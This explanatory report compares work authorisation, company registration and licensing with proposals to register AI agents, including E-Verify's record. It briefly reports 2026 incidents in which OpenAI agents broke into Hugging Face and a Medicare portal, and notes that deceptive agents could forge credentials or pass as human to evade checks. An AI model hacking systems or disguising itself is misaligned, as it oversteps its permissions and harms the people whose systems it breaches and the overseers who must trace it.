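# Work authorisation, company registration and professional licensing as models for admitting AI agents to economic life

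## What must a person or a company show before it may work, trade or practise?

Work authorisation, company registration and professional licensing are legal checks that people and companies pass before they may take a job, do business as a company or practise a regulated profession. Some legal scholars and economists now propose similar checks for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and uses tools to carry it out, for example by sending an email, making a payment or signing a contract.

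Suppose a woman in the United States takes a warehouse job, leaves after some years to open a shop, and hires an accountant to keep its books. When she starts at the warehouse, she shows her employer either a passport or a Social Security card and a driving licence, and signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that she may lawfully work in the country. The U.S. Code requires this of citizens as well as immigrants.

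A shop owner who trades alone under her own legal name need not register the business, according to the US Small Business Administration, but creditors can then claim her savings and her house to pay its debts. If she wants limited liability, the rule that a company's owners do not pay its debts from their own assets, she has to form a company. She files its name and address, the names of the people who own or run it, and the name of a "registered agent", a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers on the company's behalf. Filing usually costs less than $300. She then gets a federal tax number and applies for whatever permits her trade and town require. A bank will probably ask for the tax number and the company's founding documents before it opens an account.

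When the economist Milton Friedman described accountancy in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), anyone in most American states could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a set examination could use the title "certified public accountant". Many states were also reserving a growing range of tasks for holders of the title.

Each of these checks is a threshold requirement, a condition that someone must meet before they may lawfully take part in an activity. Unlike a rule of conduct, it applies before the activity begins. A shop breaks a ban on selling spoiled food only once it has sold some, but an owner who opens without a required permit breaks the law even if the food is excellent.

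In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) defines registration as a formal rule that a government agency must know of a person, company, property or product before it can lawfully take part in the life of a jurisdiction. A company also acquires legal personality by registering, so it can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. An unregistered shop has no legal personality apart from its owner's, so a supplier with an unpaid bill sues the owner. A licence permits its holder to do something the law otherwise forbids, and is usually granted after a test of competence and conduct.

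### The five parts of an admission system

Work authorisation, company registration and licensing all have five parts: a standard to meet, a register, a credential that proves the result, someone with a duty to check, and penalties that include revoking the permission. The importance of each part varies considerably.

Work authorisation depends on a person's legal status, not their skill. The worker must be a citizen or national, a permanent resident, or a foreigner whom the government has authorised to work. A company can register by supplying its details and paying the fee. Of the three systems, only licensing requires applicants to show that they can do the work.

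The use of registers also differs. A state office, often the Secretary of State's, keeps the list of companies, and licensing authorities commonly let the public look up a physician by name. Under the basic procedure for checking work authorisation, an American employer consults no single register. It examines documents from several agencies, and the law requires only that they reasonably appear genuine. Congress also wrote into the statute that nothing in it authorises a national identity card. Because the check relies mainly on the documents themselves, a good forgery can defeat it.

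Private parties do much of the checking. Hadfield points out that employers face penalties if they fail to verify a worker's authorisation, as do banks if they fail to verify the registration of a business that wants an account or a loan. Because these counterparties must check, the state does not have to send an inspector to every workplace. Licensing relies less on checks by counterparties. A client who hires an accountant ordinarily has no duty to look the accountant up, but in Friedman's description a practitioner who works without a licence risks a fine or a jail sentence.

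The requirements continue to apply after entry, because permission can be revoked. An employer who learns that a worker has lost permission to work may not keep the worker on, and a state can suspend or dissolve a company that stops filing its reports. Hadfield notes that professionals can lose their registration as a penalty for breaking the standards of practice. This can hurt far more than a fine because it takes away the practitioner's living.

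| Model | What it tests | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Work authorisation | Permission to be employed in the country | Workers who already have permission, and the state's control of immigration |
| Company registration | An identified entity that others can sue | Creditors, customers, tax authorities and anyone else with a claim on the company |
| Professional licensing | Competence and conduct | Clients who cannot judge the work themselves, and third parties whom bad work would harm |

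Friedman would have disputed the entry for licensing. He argued that the pressure for a licensing law comes from members of the trade, and rarely from customers they have cheated, and that practitioners then sit on the boards that decide who may enter it.

### Why registration is not licensing

Registration and licensing both put names on a list, and both can make an activity unlawful for anyone not on it. Under registration, as Friedman defines it, the state must accept anyone willing to give a name and pay the fee, if there is one, but under licensing it refuses people who fail the test.

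The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) makes the same distinction for American states. A person who registers gives a name, an address and a description of their services, but no proof of training. States commonly register building contractors this way, but rarely health workers. Under certification, which falls between registration and licensing, anyone may do the work, but only those who have passed the review may use the title.

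Everyday labels don't reliably show which system is in force. A "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a nursing facility, so the association counts it as a licence. A "registry" is only a list, and states keep one even for physicians, who need a licence. A reader can usually identify the system by asking whether someone without the credential can still lawfully do the work, and whether the authority could have refused to issue it.

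Registration and licensing also solve different problems. Friedman's example of useful registration is the taxi. A driver who picks up a passenger at night could easily rob them, so the authorities list the drivers, give each a number and require the number to be displayed in the cab. The scheme is useful because a passenger who remembers the number makes a driver who robs them traceable. It does not test whether the driver can drive. Friedman thought that a list of shops that sell firearms could similarly help the police, and that a list of shops that owe sales tax could help the treasury.

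The argument for licensing that Friedman took most seriously was that it protects people outside the transaction. If a bad doctor's mistakes start an epidemic, people who never chose that doctor fall ill. Most supporters of licensing argue instead that customers cannot judge a professional's skill. Friedman replied that certification solves this problem almost completely, because it gives customers the missing information and leaves the choice to them.

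Nebraska has turned the question into a test with four conditions, which the National Governors Association quotes. Licensing suits an occupation when:

- its practice could do the public enough harm to justify restricting entry;
- practitioners work independently, and nobody can supervise them closely;
- the law can define the work clearly enough to tell it apart from other regulated professions;
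- the work does not consist mainly of things that the general public does anyway.

The supervision condition matters most for a comparison with AI agents, because developers build agents to act for long periods without a person watching.

Friedman distrusted even registration. He wrote that it was a step towards a society in which everyone carries an identity card and tells the authorities their plans in advance. He also wrote that members of a trade would inevitably press to turn registration into certification and certification into licensing. That pressure may well be constant, but it does not always succeed. Sixty years later, the National Governors Association still named building contractors as a trade that states commonly register rather than certify or license.

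### From surnames to pesticides

States first built registers to raise taxes and armies. Qin rulers in China imposed legal surnames from the fourth century BCE, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists the purposes as taxation, forced labour and conscription. In ancient Athens, registration already controlled access to economic life. A man born to two Athenian parents became a citizen once he registered in his father's village unit, and only citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract.

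Europe adopted fixed surnames much later. Hadfield puts the delay at a thousand years, but the political scientist James Scott, on whose work she draws, implies a longer one. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a summary of his book *Seeing Like a State*, Scott writes that most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century. When Florence tried in 1427 to record the name, age, wealth and land of every inhabitant, a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. The survey failed, largely because people who understood its purpose stalled.

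Officials also wanted land maps that showed each plot and who owed tax on it, to replace overlapping local customs that only neighbours understood. Those records later gained a commercial use that is now more important than the original one. A bank will lend against a house because a public register shows who owns it.

Registers also grew out of trade. Medieval rulers granted guilds the exclusive right to carry on particular trades, and colonial powers later chartered companies for overseas commerce. Guilds and companies kept lists of their members and owners. Hadfield acknowledges that these arrangements controlled entry and divided wealth among insiders and the ruler, so the complaint that registration protects incumbents is about as old as registration itself. Modern governments extended registration to things. American law now requires it for cars, each with its own vehicle identification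 number, and for medical devices, pesticides and individual offerings of securities.

All these registers achieve what Scott calls legibility. A place is legible to the state when an official who has never been there can tell its people, plots and roads apart. Scott's example is a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and both names work locally because each gives the road's destination. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher could not tell from that name which road a caller meant. The state avoids this confusion by labelling the road Route 77 on its maps.

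Legibility has drawbacks, which are Scott's main subject. A register records one feature of a thing and omits the rest, and people then adapt to the feature that counts. From the 1790s until 1917 France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which were a fair proxy for size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony changed the forest itself, replanting mixed woodland as straight rows of a single species that were easy to count and cut. Yields held up for nearly a century and then fell steeply as the soil became depleted.

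Two economists offered counterarguments to Scott in Cato Unbound. Donald Boudreaux argued that standard, widely readable information lets strangers do business over long distances, and gave the Social Security number as an example of a state identifier that businesses have adopted for their own purposes. Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. Scott's examples do not refute either point. They are stronger evidence against registers that record the wrong thing than against registers in general, and they show that choosing what to record matters at least as much as deciding to keep a record.

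### Rules and the infrastructure beneath them

Hadfield separates substantive rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, from legal infrastructure. Legal infrastructure is the rules, institutions and processes a society uses to make and apply substantive rules, including registers, courts and identity systems.

To see how one depends on the other, suppose a supplier delivers a broken freezer to the shop. A substantive rule entitles the shopkeeper to a refund, but to enforce it she must name a defendant, find an address for serving the papers, and choose a court with power over the supplier. If the supplier is a company, its registration gives her the name and address and makes the company itself capable of being sued, so she does not have to find out who its shareholders are. Without the register, she would still have a right to the refund but no practical way to enforce it.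 Registration also helps the supplier, because customers are more willing to contract with a company they can sue.

People rarely notice these systems until they stop working, and Hadfield thinks the debate over AI regulation overlooks them too. By the middle of 2025, legislators in American states had introduced more than a thousand bills on AI. She says most of the effort in the field goes into what the rules should require of developers and users, and much less into the registers and institutions needed to apply them. Hadfield and Koh, writing in September 2025, found that no infrastructure existed for identifying and registering AI agents.

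## Why might AI agents need to be admitted at all?

Hadfield (2024) made the case for building that infrastructure to a general audience in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*, an October 2024 essay for *Fortune*. The essay compared AI agents with two other newcomers to the economy. Job applicants have to show that they are allowed to work, and company founders have to register the company and name someone who will accept legal papers, but an AI agent could start doing business without doing either.

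The essay starts from the claim that AI companies are now building actors as well as tools. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had recently said that he expected more AI agents than people. Agents have since become common online. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had grown by more than 1,700%. The growth figure counts requests rather than purchases, and most requests probably create no legal obligation. But the same article cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category.

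### An agent told to make a million dollars

Hadfield's main example comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI. Suleyman proposed testing an AI system by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. In the 2024 essay and again in the 2026 article in the journal *PNAS*, Hadfield lists what the system might have to do:

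- commission a survey from a market research firm;
- find out which product regulations apply, and then comply with them or not;
- sign contracts with suppliers;
- arrange warehousing and delivery, including who bears the risk of loss and who insures the goods;
- hire people for particular tasks;
- open an online shop, set prices and take orders;
- answer claims that it has broken a contract, infringed a copyright or harmed competition.

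Nearly every item creates a legal relationship, which needs a person or company on each side. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot be the buyer in a supply contract or the employer of a packer. Hadfield asks who is the buyer or employer instead, and who could sue if a supplier defrauded the business. The second question matters to the agent's user as much as to its customers.

Hadfield calls it "glib" to answer that the user is the party to everything an agent does, partly because outsiders may not be able to find the user. A dispute may arise months after the user gave the instruction, and the user may never have appeared in any of the agent's emails or contracts. In 2024 she wrote that no specific rule required users to identify themselves. Even if someone could trace an agent to its user, the search would cost money. People enforce their rights less often when enforcement costs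 more, which weakens the deterrent for everyone.

With the AI agents on sale in mid-2025, sellers still knew who the customer was. OpenAI's Operator, which could use a web browser, needed the user to enter a name and card details before it could buy groceries or an airline ticket. Developers are working to remove that step.

Hadfield's other objection is that even when the user has been found, courts will find it very hard to hold them responsible for everything their agents did. Courts mostly hold people responsible for harm that they should have foreseen and could have avoided. Developers build agents by machine learning and cannot fully predict how the agents will behave, so a user who asked for a profitable shop could argue that nobody would have expected what the agent did. Hadfield concluded that legislators who want users to be responsible for everything their agents do will have to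 write that into law.

In 2025, Hadfield and Koh linked this prediction to the existing law of agency and product liability. Under the law of agency, a principal (someone who acts through another person) is responsible for acts within the other person's actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal allowed, while apparent authority covers what the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe was allowed. An instruction to make $1 million sets few limits, and it is unclear whether users have the technical means to impose any. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless, but it has exceptions for consumer behaviour and later causes that the manufacturer could not foresee.

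The *PNAS* article depends less on predicting what courts will do. Even if a legislature makes users or the developers of the underlying models strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault, someone with a claim still needs to know whom to sue and where to send the papers. On this argument, registration is useful whichever liability rule a country chooses. Hadfield adds that private identification schemes can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction, so a stranger harmed by an agent would need a public register. She also wants counterparties to check registration before dealing with an agent, and thinks some agents may eventually need legal personality of their own.

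This argument is better than the one from 2024 because it holds even if courts are strict with users. But it depends on users being hard to find, which is a question of fact.

### The case that existing law is enough

The opposing case starts from the idea that an AI agent is a tool. American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarises case law and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same legal position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

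That directly answers Hadfield and Koh. A principal's liability is limited because the principal acts through another person with a will of their own. If the program is only equipment, the user has acted personally and cannot plead that the program exceeded its authority. But the drafters qualified their statement with the words "at present", and they wrote it long before anyone could tell a program to start a business.

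Statutes also allow a contract to be valid when no human looked at it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every American state except New York, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew about their actions or read the terms. A claimant may prove in any manner that an electronic record was a particular person's act, including with payment records or server logs.

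E-SIGN, a federal statute from 2000, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. The protection applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN contains no test for attribution, and Hadfield thinks the law is unclear on this point.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed the passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The passenger could easily tell whom to sue, though, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website.

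The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, holds the existing-law view most plainly. In April 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers that it would use its current powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become a general regulator of AI, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*. Ferguson went further on 25 September, when he compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do and criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people to escape blame, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He said Congress should consider new powers only after product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient.

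Ferguson has been more cautious about acting against companies that only supply a tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing software could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the agency should not punish a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose product, and under his leadership the FTC withdrew the order by the end of 2025. His remarks on agents therefore apply most clearly to businesses that use them. The agency has also turned its attention to developers whose own agents caused trouble. Zweifel-Keegan describes press reports of a formal FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

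The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, partly agrees with the administration. In September 2026 she called for enforcing existing law against dangerous AI products, according to *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (Common Dreams, 2026). In an interview three weeks later, she also asked Congress to help regulate AI, as ABC News (2026) reported in an article on her rejection of a self-policing "constitution" that AI leaders had signed. So Khan thinks existing law applies to AI companies, but she does not say it is enough.

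That law has gaps even when everyone knows which company is responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but that hacking law fits those actions badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. If an agent breaks in and nobody at the company meant it to, prosecutors may find no one who had the required intent.

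Ordinary shopping raises a milder version of the problem. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill of July 2026, would let consumers send agents to shop on large platforms, but it leaves open when an agent binds its user and who bears the loss if the agent acts without authority. Writing about the bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The firm thinks the rules on unauthorised payments and on cancelling contracts offer only partial analogies.

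### A deposit and no delivery

Suppose an agent on Suleyman's instruction sells made-to-order tables. A customer pays a $400 deposit and the table never arrives.

If the shop's website names the company behind it, existing law works well. The company broke its contract with the customer, and liability for breach of contract does not generally depend on fault, so she need not show that anyone was careless or could have predicted the agent's behaviour. Hadfield's point about foreseeability matters little here because it applies mainly to negligence, and even in a negligence claim, a missed delivery is one of the most predictable problems a shop can have. A register of agents would not help this customer find the company, because she already has its address.

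Now suppose the website names nobody. The customer has the same right to her $400, but she may need a court order to make the hosting firm or payment processor reveal the account holder, and getting one would cost more than she lost. Hadfield has this situation in mind, and a register that linked the shop's agent to a responsible person would help.

But existing law already covers part of it. Suleyman's agent sells on a retail platform, and since 2023 the INFORM Consumers Act has required American online marketplaces to verify the identity, bank account and tax number of high-volume sellers. Those with at least $20,000 in annual revenue on the platform must also give buyers a name and contact details. An agent on its way to $1 million would pass that threshold early. The bank that holds the shop's account has to check who opened it, and a customer who paid by credit card can dispute the charge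 without finding the seller.

The gap is therefore narrower than the 2024 essay implies, covering only agents that sell through their own websites and take payment outside the banking system. Hadfield and colleagues point out that cryptocurrencies have no built-in identity check and no way to reverse a payment. Human swindlers use this gap too. Agents may worsen the problem by making it cheap to open anonymous shops in large numbers, though this is a prediction.

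Product liability would probably not help the customer either. A claim against the developer for a defective product generally covers injury and damage to other property, but the customer has only lost money on a deal.

Foreseeability matters more when the victim has no contract. Suppose the agent falls behind on its orders and publishes false safety warnings about a rival's tables. The rival must usually show that some person was at fault, and the user can answer that they only told the agent to sell furniture. The *Restatement*'s approach points towards liability, while Hadfield's prediction and Ohm's testimony suggest that a court might hesitate. With a register, the rival would have a defendant to sue, but the court would still have to decide whether that defendant was liable.

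### How long it took to name the company in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how hard it is in practice to connect an agent with a company. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was the first victim to come forward, announcing on 16 July that AI agents had broken into its systems. The public did not learn whose agents they were until five days later, on 21 July, when OpenAI said they were its own. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* that other services had been breached too.

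The Australian case took much longer. The victim was Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
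| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 97 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same when he disclosed the breach (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also rebuked the company for taking too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

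A register could have saved Hugging Face five days at most, and only if the agents had carried a registration number that Hugging Face could look up. This is doubtful for two reasons. OpenAI was testing these agents and had not released them to do business, so a register of commercial agents might not have listed them. And an agent already acting outside its permission may not present its registration number.

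A register would have saved little or no time in the Medicare case. Nothing in the tabled documents suggests that anyone at Services Australia was looking for a culprit before OpenAI's email, which disclosed both the breach and who was responsible. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident, then at least another 29 to tell the agency. Closer monitoring would have shortened the first delay, and a legal duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened the second.

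OpenAI named itself in both cases. Hadfield and colleagues warn that later incidents may be harder to trace, because a malicious user could hide, or an AI system with no human behind it could run on poorly monitored computers. Neither is likely to register voluntarily, so a register would help against them only if banks, platforms and other counterparties refused to deal with unregistered agents.

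The FTC's approach also depends on knowing whom to investigate. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses will need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. Such logs could settle many arguments about authority and fault, but an investigator has to know which company holds them.

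## What would work authorisation for AI agents look like?

Hadfield wants the law to require banks, platforms and other counterparties to verify an agent's registration before dealing with it. The idea comes partly from American immigration law, which since 1986 has required employers to check that their workers are permitted to work. Researchers have studied that system closely, so its record suggests where a similar duty on an agent's customers and suppliers might succeed or fail.

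### How an American employer checks a worker

Congress created the duty in the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986, which for the first time penalised employers who knowingly hired unauthorised immigrants. Under the law, employers fill out a form called the I-9 and keep it for inspectors. It contains the worker's signed statement and the employer's declaration that the worker's documents appear genuine.

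Forged documents soon became common, according to the Migration Policy Institute's 2025 analysis, *Employment Verification*. The word "knowingly" also let dishonest employers accept forgeries and plead ignorance.

In 1996 Congress responded with pilot programmes for electronic checks. The only one that survives began in November 1997 and was due to end four years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification* (2016), but Congress kept extending it. It is now called E-Verify, and it works as follows:

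1. The employer hires the worker and completes the I-9. It may not run the check on people who have only applied for a job.
2. Within three business days, the employer enters the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status on a website.
3. E-Verify compares these details with Social Security records and, for noncitizens and some naturalised citizens, with Department of Homeland Security records. For some documents it also displays a stored photograph, which the employer compares with the one on the worker's card.
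4. If the records match, the employer usually sees at once that the worker is authorised. If they do not, E-Verify issues a "tentative nonconfirmation". The employer must tell the worker, who has eight business days to contact the right agency, and may not dismiss them in the meantime.
5. If the worker does not clear up the mismatch, E-Verify issues a "final nonconfirmation". The employer must then dismiss the worker or risk a penalty.

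A worker who receives a final nonconfirmation by mistake has no formal way to appeal, according to *Statement of Jessie Hahn* (2025), testimony to Congress for a legal advocacy group that opposes expanding E-Verify.

Every employer must complete the I-9, but E-Verify is voluntary for most. By June 2025 only 14% of American employers had joined. Ten states require all or most employers to use E-Verify, and another eleven require it of public employers or contractors.

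The government has rarely punished employers. The Migration Policy Institute reports that from 2005 to 2023, worksite operations led to the arrest of more than three times as many workers as employers. In most years since 1986, prosecutors charged fewer than 15 employers nationwide. The institute attributes this partly to the difficulty of proving what an employer knew and to the political influence of some industries.

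### How often E-Verify is wrong

E-Verify can flag a worker who has permission to work or clear one who does not. The fullest evidence on both errors is in *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), which the research firm Westat wrote for the Department of Homeland Security. Westat examined about 1.7 million cases from April to June 2008 and estimated that E-Verify initially flagged 0.8% of authorised workers but cleared about 54% of unauthorised ones.

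The 54% figure is uncertain, and Westat gave a plausible range of 37% to 64%. Nobody knew the true status of every worker, so Westat combined the case records with assumptions drawn from census data and immigration research. The error clearly arises because a worker can use the details of a real person who has permission to work. E-Verify will correctly report that the person with those details may work, but it cannot establish whether that is the person who was hired.

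Westat's overall accuracy figure of about 96% obscures the problem. About 94% of the workers in the sample had permission to work, so a system that approved everybody would have been nearly as accurate.

E-Verify wrongly flagged 2.6% of authorised workers born abroad and 0.1% of those born in the United States, largely because government databases were slow to record changes of status.

Accuracy for authorised workers later improved. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs E-Verify, published the main results of a second Westat study, from 2012, in its *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*. The study found that the rate of mistaken mismatches had fallen to 0.3% by the spring of 2010. About 94% of the final nonconfirmations in fiscal 2009 went to people who lacked permission to work. Westat estimated that the share would have been almost 99%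 if employers had told every worker about the mismatch and explained how to contest it. Most of the wrongful refusals therefore depended on a mistake by the employer as well as one in the records.

USCIS has since added passport photographs and some driving licence data, but the Migration Policy Institute still names borrowed identities as the main weakness. Hahn says no outside evaluation of the error rates has appeared since 2012. Jenks, who wants Congress to make E-Verify compulsory, told a House committee in 2025 that the system had confirmed 97.8% of recent cases almost instantly. That figure does not show how many of the people confirmed had permission to work.

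Employers also depend on the system working. E-Verify went offline from 1 to 9 October 2025 because the federal government had shut down. USCIS has acknowledged that a fault in the spring of 2025 may have produced final nonconfirmations for workers who had already visited a Social Security office to correct their records.

### What happened when states made the check compulsory

Arizona required every employer to use E-Verify from January 2008. In *Employment Effects of State Legislation against the Hiring of Unauthorized Immigrant Workers*, Bohn and Lofstrom (2012) measured the effect using synthetic control, comparing Arizona after the law with a weighted mix of other states whose employment trends had matched Arizona's before it. Survey data do not record who is unauthorised, so they studied noncitizen Hispanic men with no education beyond high school, a group with a high proportion of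 unauthorised workers.

The share of these men in waged jobs fell by 11.4 percentage points relative to the comparison states, while the share who were self-employed rose by 8.3 points, roughly doubling. Arizona's law did not count independent contractors as employees, so a builder could engage a man as a contractor instead of an employee without checking his authorisation to work. Bohn and Lofstrom found no gain in employment for the workers most likely to compete with these men.

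The financial crisis hit Arizona at the same time, which makes the result less certain. Bohn and Lofstrom answer that employment in neighbouring areas fell about as sharply. Some people also left the state or stayed away. A companion study, *Did the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act Reduce the State's Unauthorized Immigrant Population?* (Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael, 2014), found a significant fall in the proportion of Arizona's residents who were Hispanic noncitizens.

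*Employment Eligibility Verification Requirements and Local Labor Market Outcomes* (Ayromloo, Feigenberg and Lubotsky, 2020) compared counties in every state that had a mandate for private employers with counties elsewhere, before and after each law passed. Employment among people who were probably undocumented fell by 19.8%, and again native-born workers did not benefit. Outside Arizona, there was no sign that undocumented people moved away.

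They also obtained government records of who used E-Verify and found that many employers ignored the law. A mandate raised the share of new hires that employers checked by only about 15 percentage points. In 2015, firms with fewer than 20 workers checked about 6% of their new hires, compared with more than 40% at larger firms. Small firms have to spread the cost of setting up the system and training staff over fewer hires. Workers moved from the larger firms to the smaller ones, and those who already had a job became less likely to leave it, since the check applies only to new hires.

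Economists disagree about the size of these effects. When Ayromloo and colleagues allowed each county or group of states its own long-run trend, as earlier studies had done, their estimate of the fall in Hispanic employment shrank from 9.4% to 3.7% and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this method hides effects that grow over time. *The impact of E‐Verify mandates on labor market outcomes* (Orrenius and Zavodny, 2015) found that mandates lowered the hourly pay of Mexican men who were probably unauthorised and drew more women from the same group into the labour force. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, an earlier version of that research found that the men's pay fell by about 7.8%, while their chance of having a job changed little.

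All these studies found some harm to the workers the laws targeted. But many of those workers kept working, either for lower pay or in places where nobody checked them.

### Who would check an agent, and what would they see?

In the 2024 essay, Hadfield proposed that anyone who transacts with an AI agent should have to verify its identity and registration. The *PNAS* article argues that the duty should fall on buyers as well as sellers, because sellers who don't register lose business if customers face penalties for dealing with them. Hadfield makes this argument first for advanced AI models, where only commercial purchasers would have to check, and then applies it to agents.

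Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose similar duties for both sides of a transaction. An agent that takes economically significant actions would have to present a digital credential, and the business or platform dealing with it would have to check the credential against a public register. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. Limiting the duty to check to businesses and platforms seems more practical than applying it to "anyone", as Hadfield does, because shoppers have no good way to inspect a credential and a platform can do it for all of them at once.

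Arbel, a law professor, and his co-authors give four reasons why voluntary checks would not be enough:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so had no chance to check anything.
- A deceptive agent can present a false credential.
- Some counterparties, such as money launderers, want the agent to be anonymous.
- Others would rather not know, because checking costs money and may lose them a sale.

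A legal duty helps most with reluctant businesses. It does not give the pedestrian a chance to check, but requiring every such agent to register could still help trace the owner.

The two proposals differ on what the counterparty would see. Hadfield's essay proposes that every transaction disclose the person or business responsible for the agent. Arbel and colleagues would normally show only that the credential is valid and what it permits, as a shop can accept a bank card without learning everything the bank knows about its holder. Investigators could obtain the owner's name later. This protects privacy, but the customer who lost her deposit on a table might again need a court order to get the name.

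| | Worker in the United States | AI agent under these proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The employer | The business or platform that deals with the agent |
| What the checker sees | Documents, and sometimes an E-Verify result | A digital credential and the register's response |
| When the check happens | Once, after hiring | Before a transaction |
| What limits the permission can carry | An end date or, on some visas, a single employer | A type of asset, an amount, a market and an end date |
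| Who bears the penalty | The employer, while the worker loses the job | The agent's operator and the counterparty |

Checks on agents have to be faster than checks on workers, because a job lasts for months. A check three days later would be useless for an online sale that can finish in seconds. Arbel and colleagues expect verification to take between a tenth and a third of a second. But if the law forbids dealing with an agent the register has not confirmed, an outage like E-Verify's in October 2025 could stop a great deal of trade.

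Legislators would also have to decide what happens when the register is wrong. In 2025 a police department in Maine hired an officer who had no valid permission to work, after E-Verify had cleared him. The Department of Homeland Security, which had been urging employers to use E-Verify, called the police department's reliance on it "reckless". Businesses will have less reason to check agents if a clean result gives them no protection.

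A more basic difficulty is that a counterparty may not know it is dealing with an agent. An employer can see that it is hiring a person, but an agent that uses its owner's browser, name and bank card may look exactly like its owner. Arbel and colleagues would place no new duty on people who act for themselves, so an operator could avoid the check by having the agent pass as human. Arizona's contractor exemption similarly lets work continue under a label that does not trigger the check. Governments could penalise operators who hide an agent's nature, but would still have to catch them. Checking every customer would prevent this evasion, but it would require the general identity system that Congress refused to authorise when it wrote the rules for workers.

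### Permission for one task and one sponsor

Some American visas let a foreigner work only for the employer named in their papers. Westat recommended that E-Verify return a separate "conditionally authorised" result for these workers, because a plain "authorised" could mislead a different employer. USCIS replied that a different employer could not accept those papers, but agreed to study the idea.

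A register of agents could include such limits in its response. Under the scheme Arbel and colleagues describe, an entry might limit an agent to one class of asset and a single market, cap what it can commit its owner to at $10,000, and require it to stop on a set date. A transaction outside those limits would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the credit limit.

The user who asked for a good hotel in New York could register a limit of $300 a night. A hotel that tried to sell the agent a $900 room would see that the agent had no authority to accept. The hotel could not later argue that the agent had seemed to have permission, and the user would not need to prove what they had privately told the agent. Public limits would settle many of the disputes over authority that existing law leaves open.

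The nearest equivalent of a visa sponsor is the responsible person, the human or company that answers legally for what the agent does. But a government decides what a visa allows, while in this scheme the owner mostly sets the limits and can raise them. The scheme is therefore closer to a company telling its bank which employees may sign cheques. Neither Hadfield nor Arbel and colleagues propose a work permit in the fuller sense, in which a state decides how many agents may enter a trade or which jobs they may take.

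Arbel and colleagues also offer a lighter version that would apply only in riskier fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, or where strangers are bound to meet the agent, as on the roads. A café would not have to check the agent that orders a customer's lunch, but unregistered agents could trade in more places.

### AI agents as immigrants

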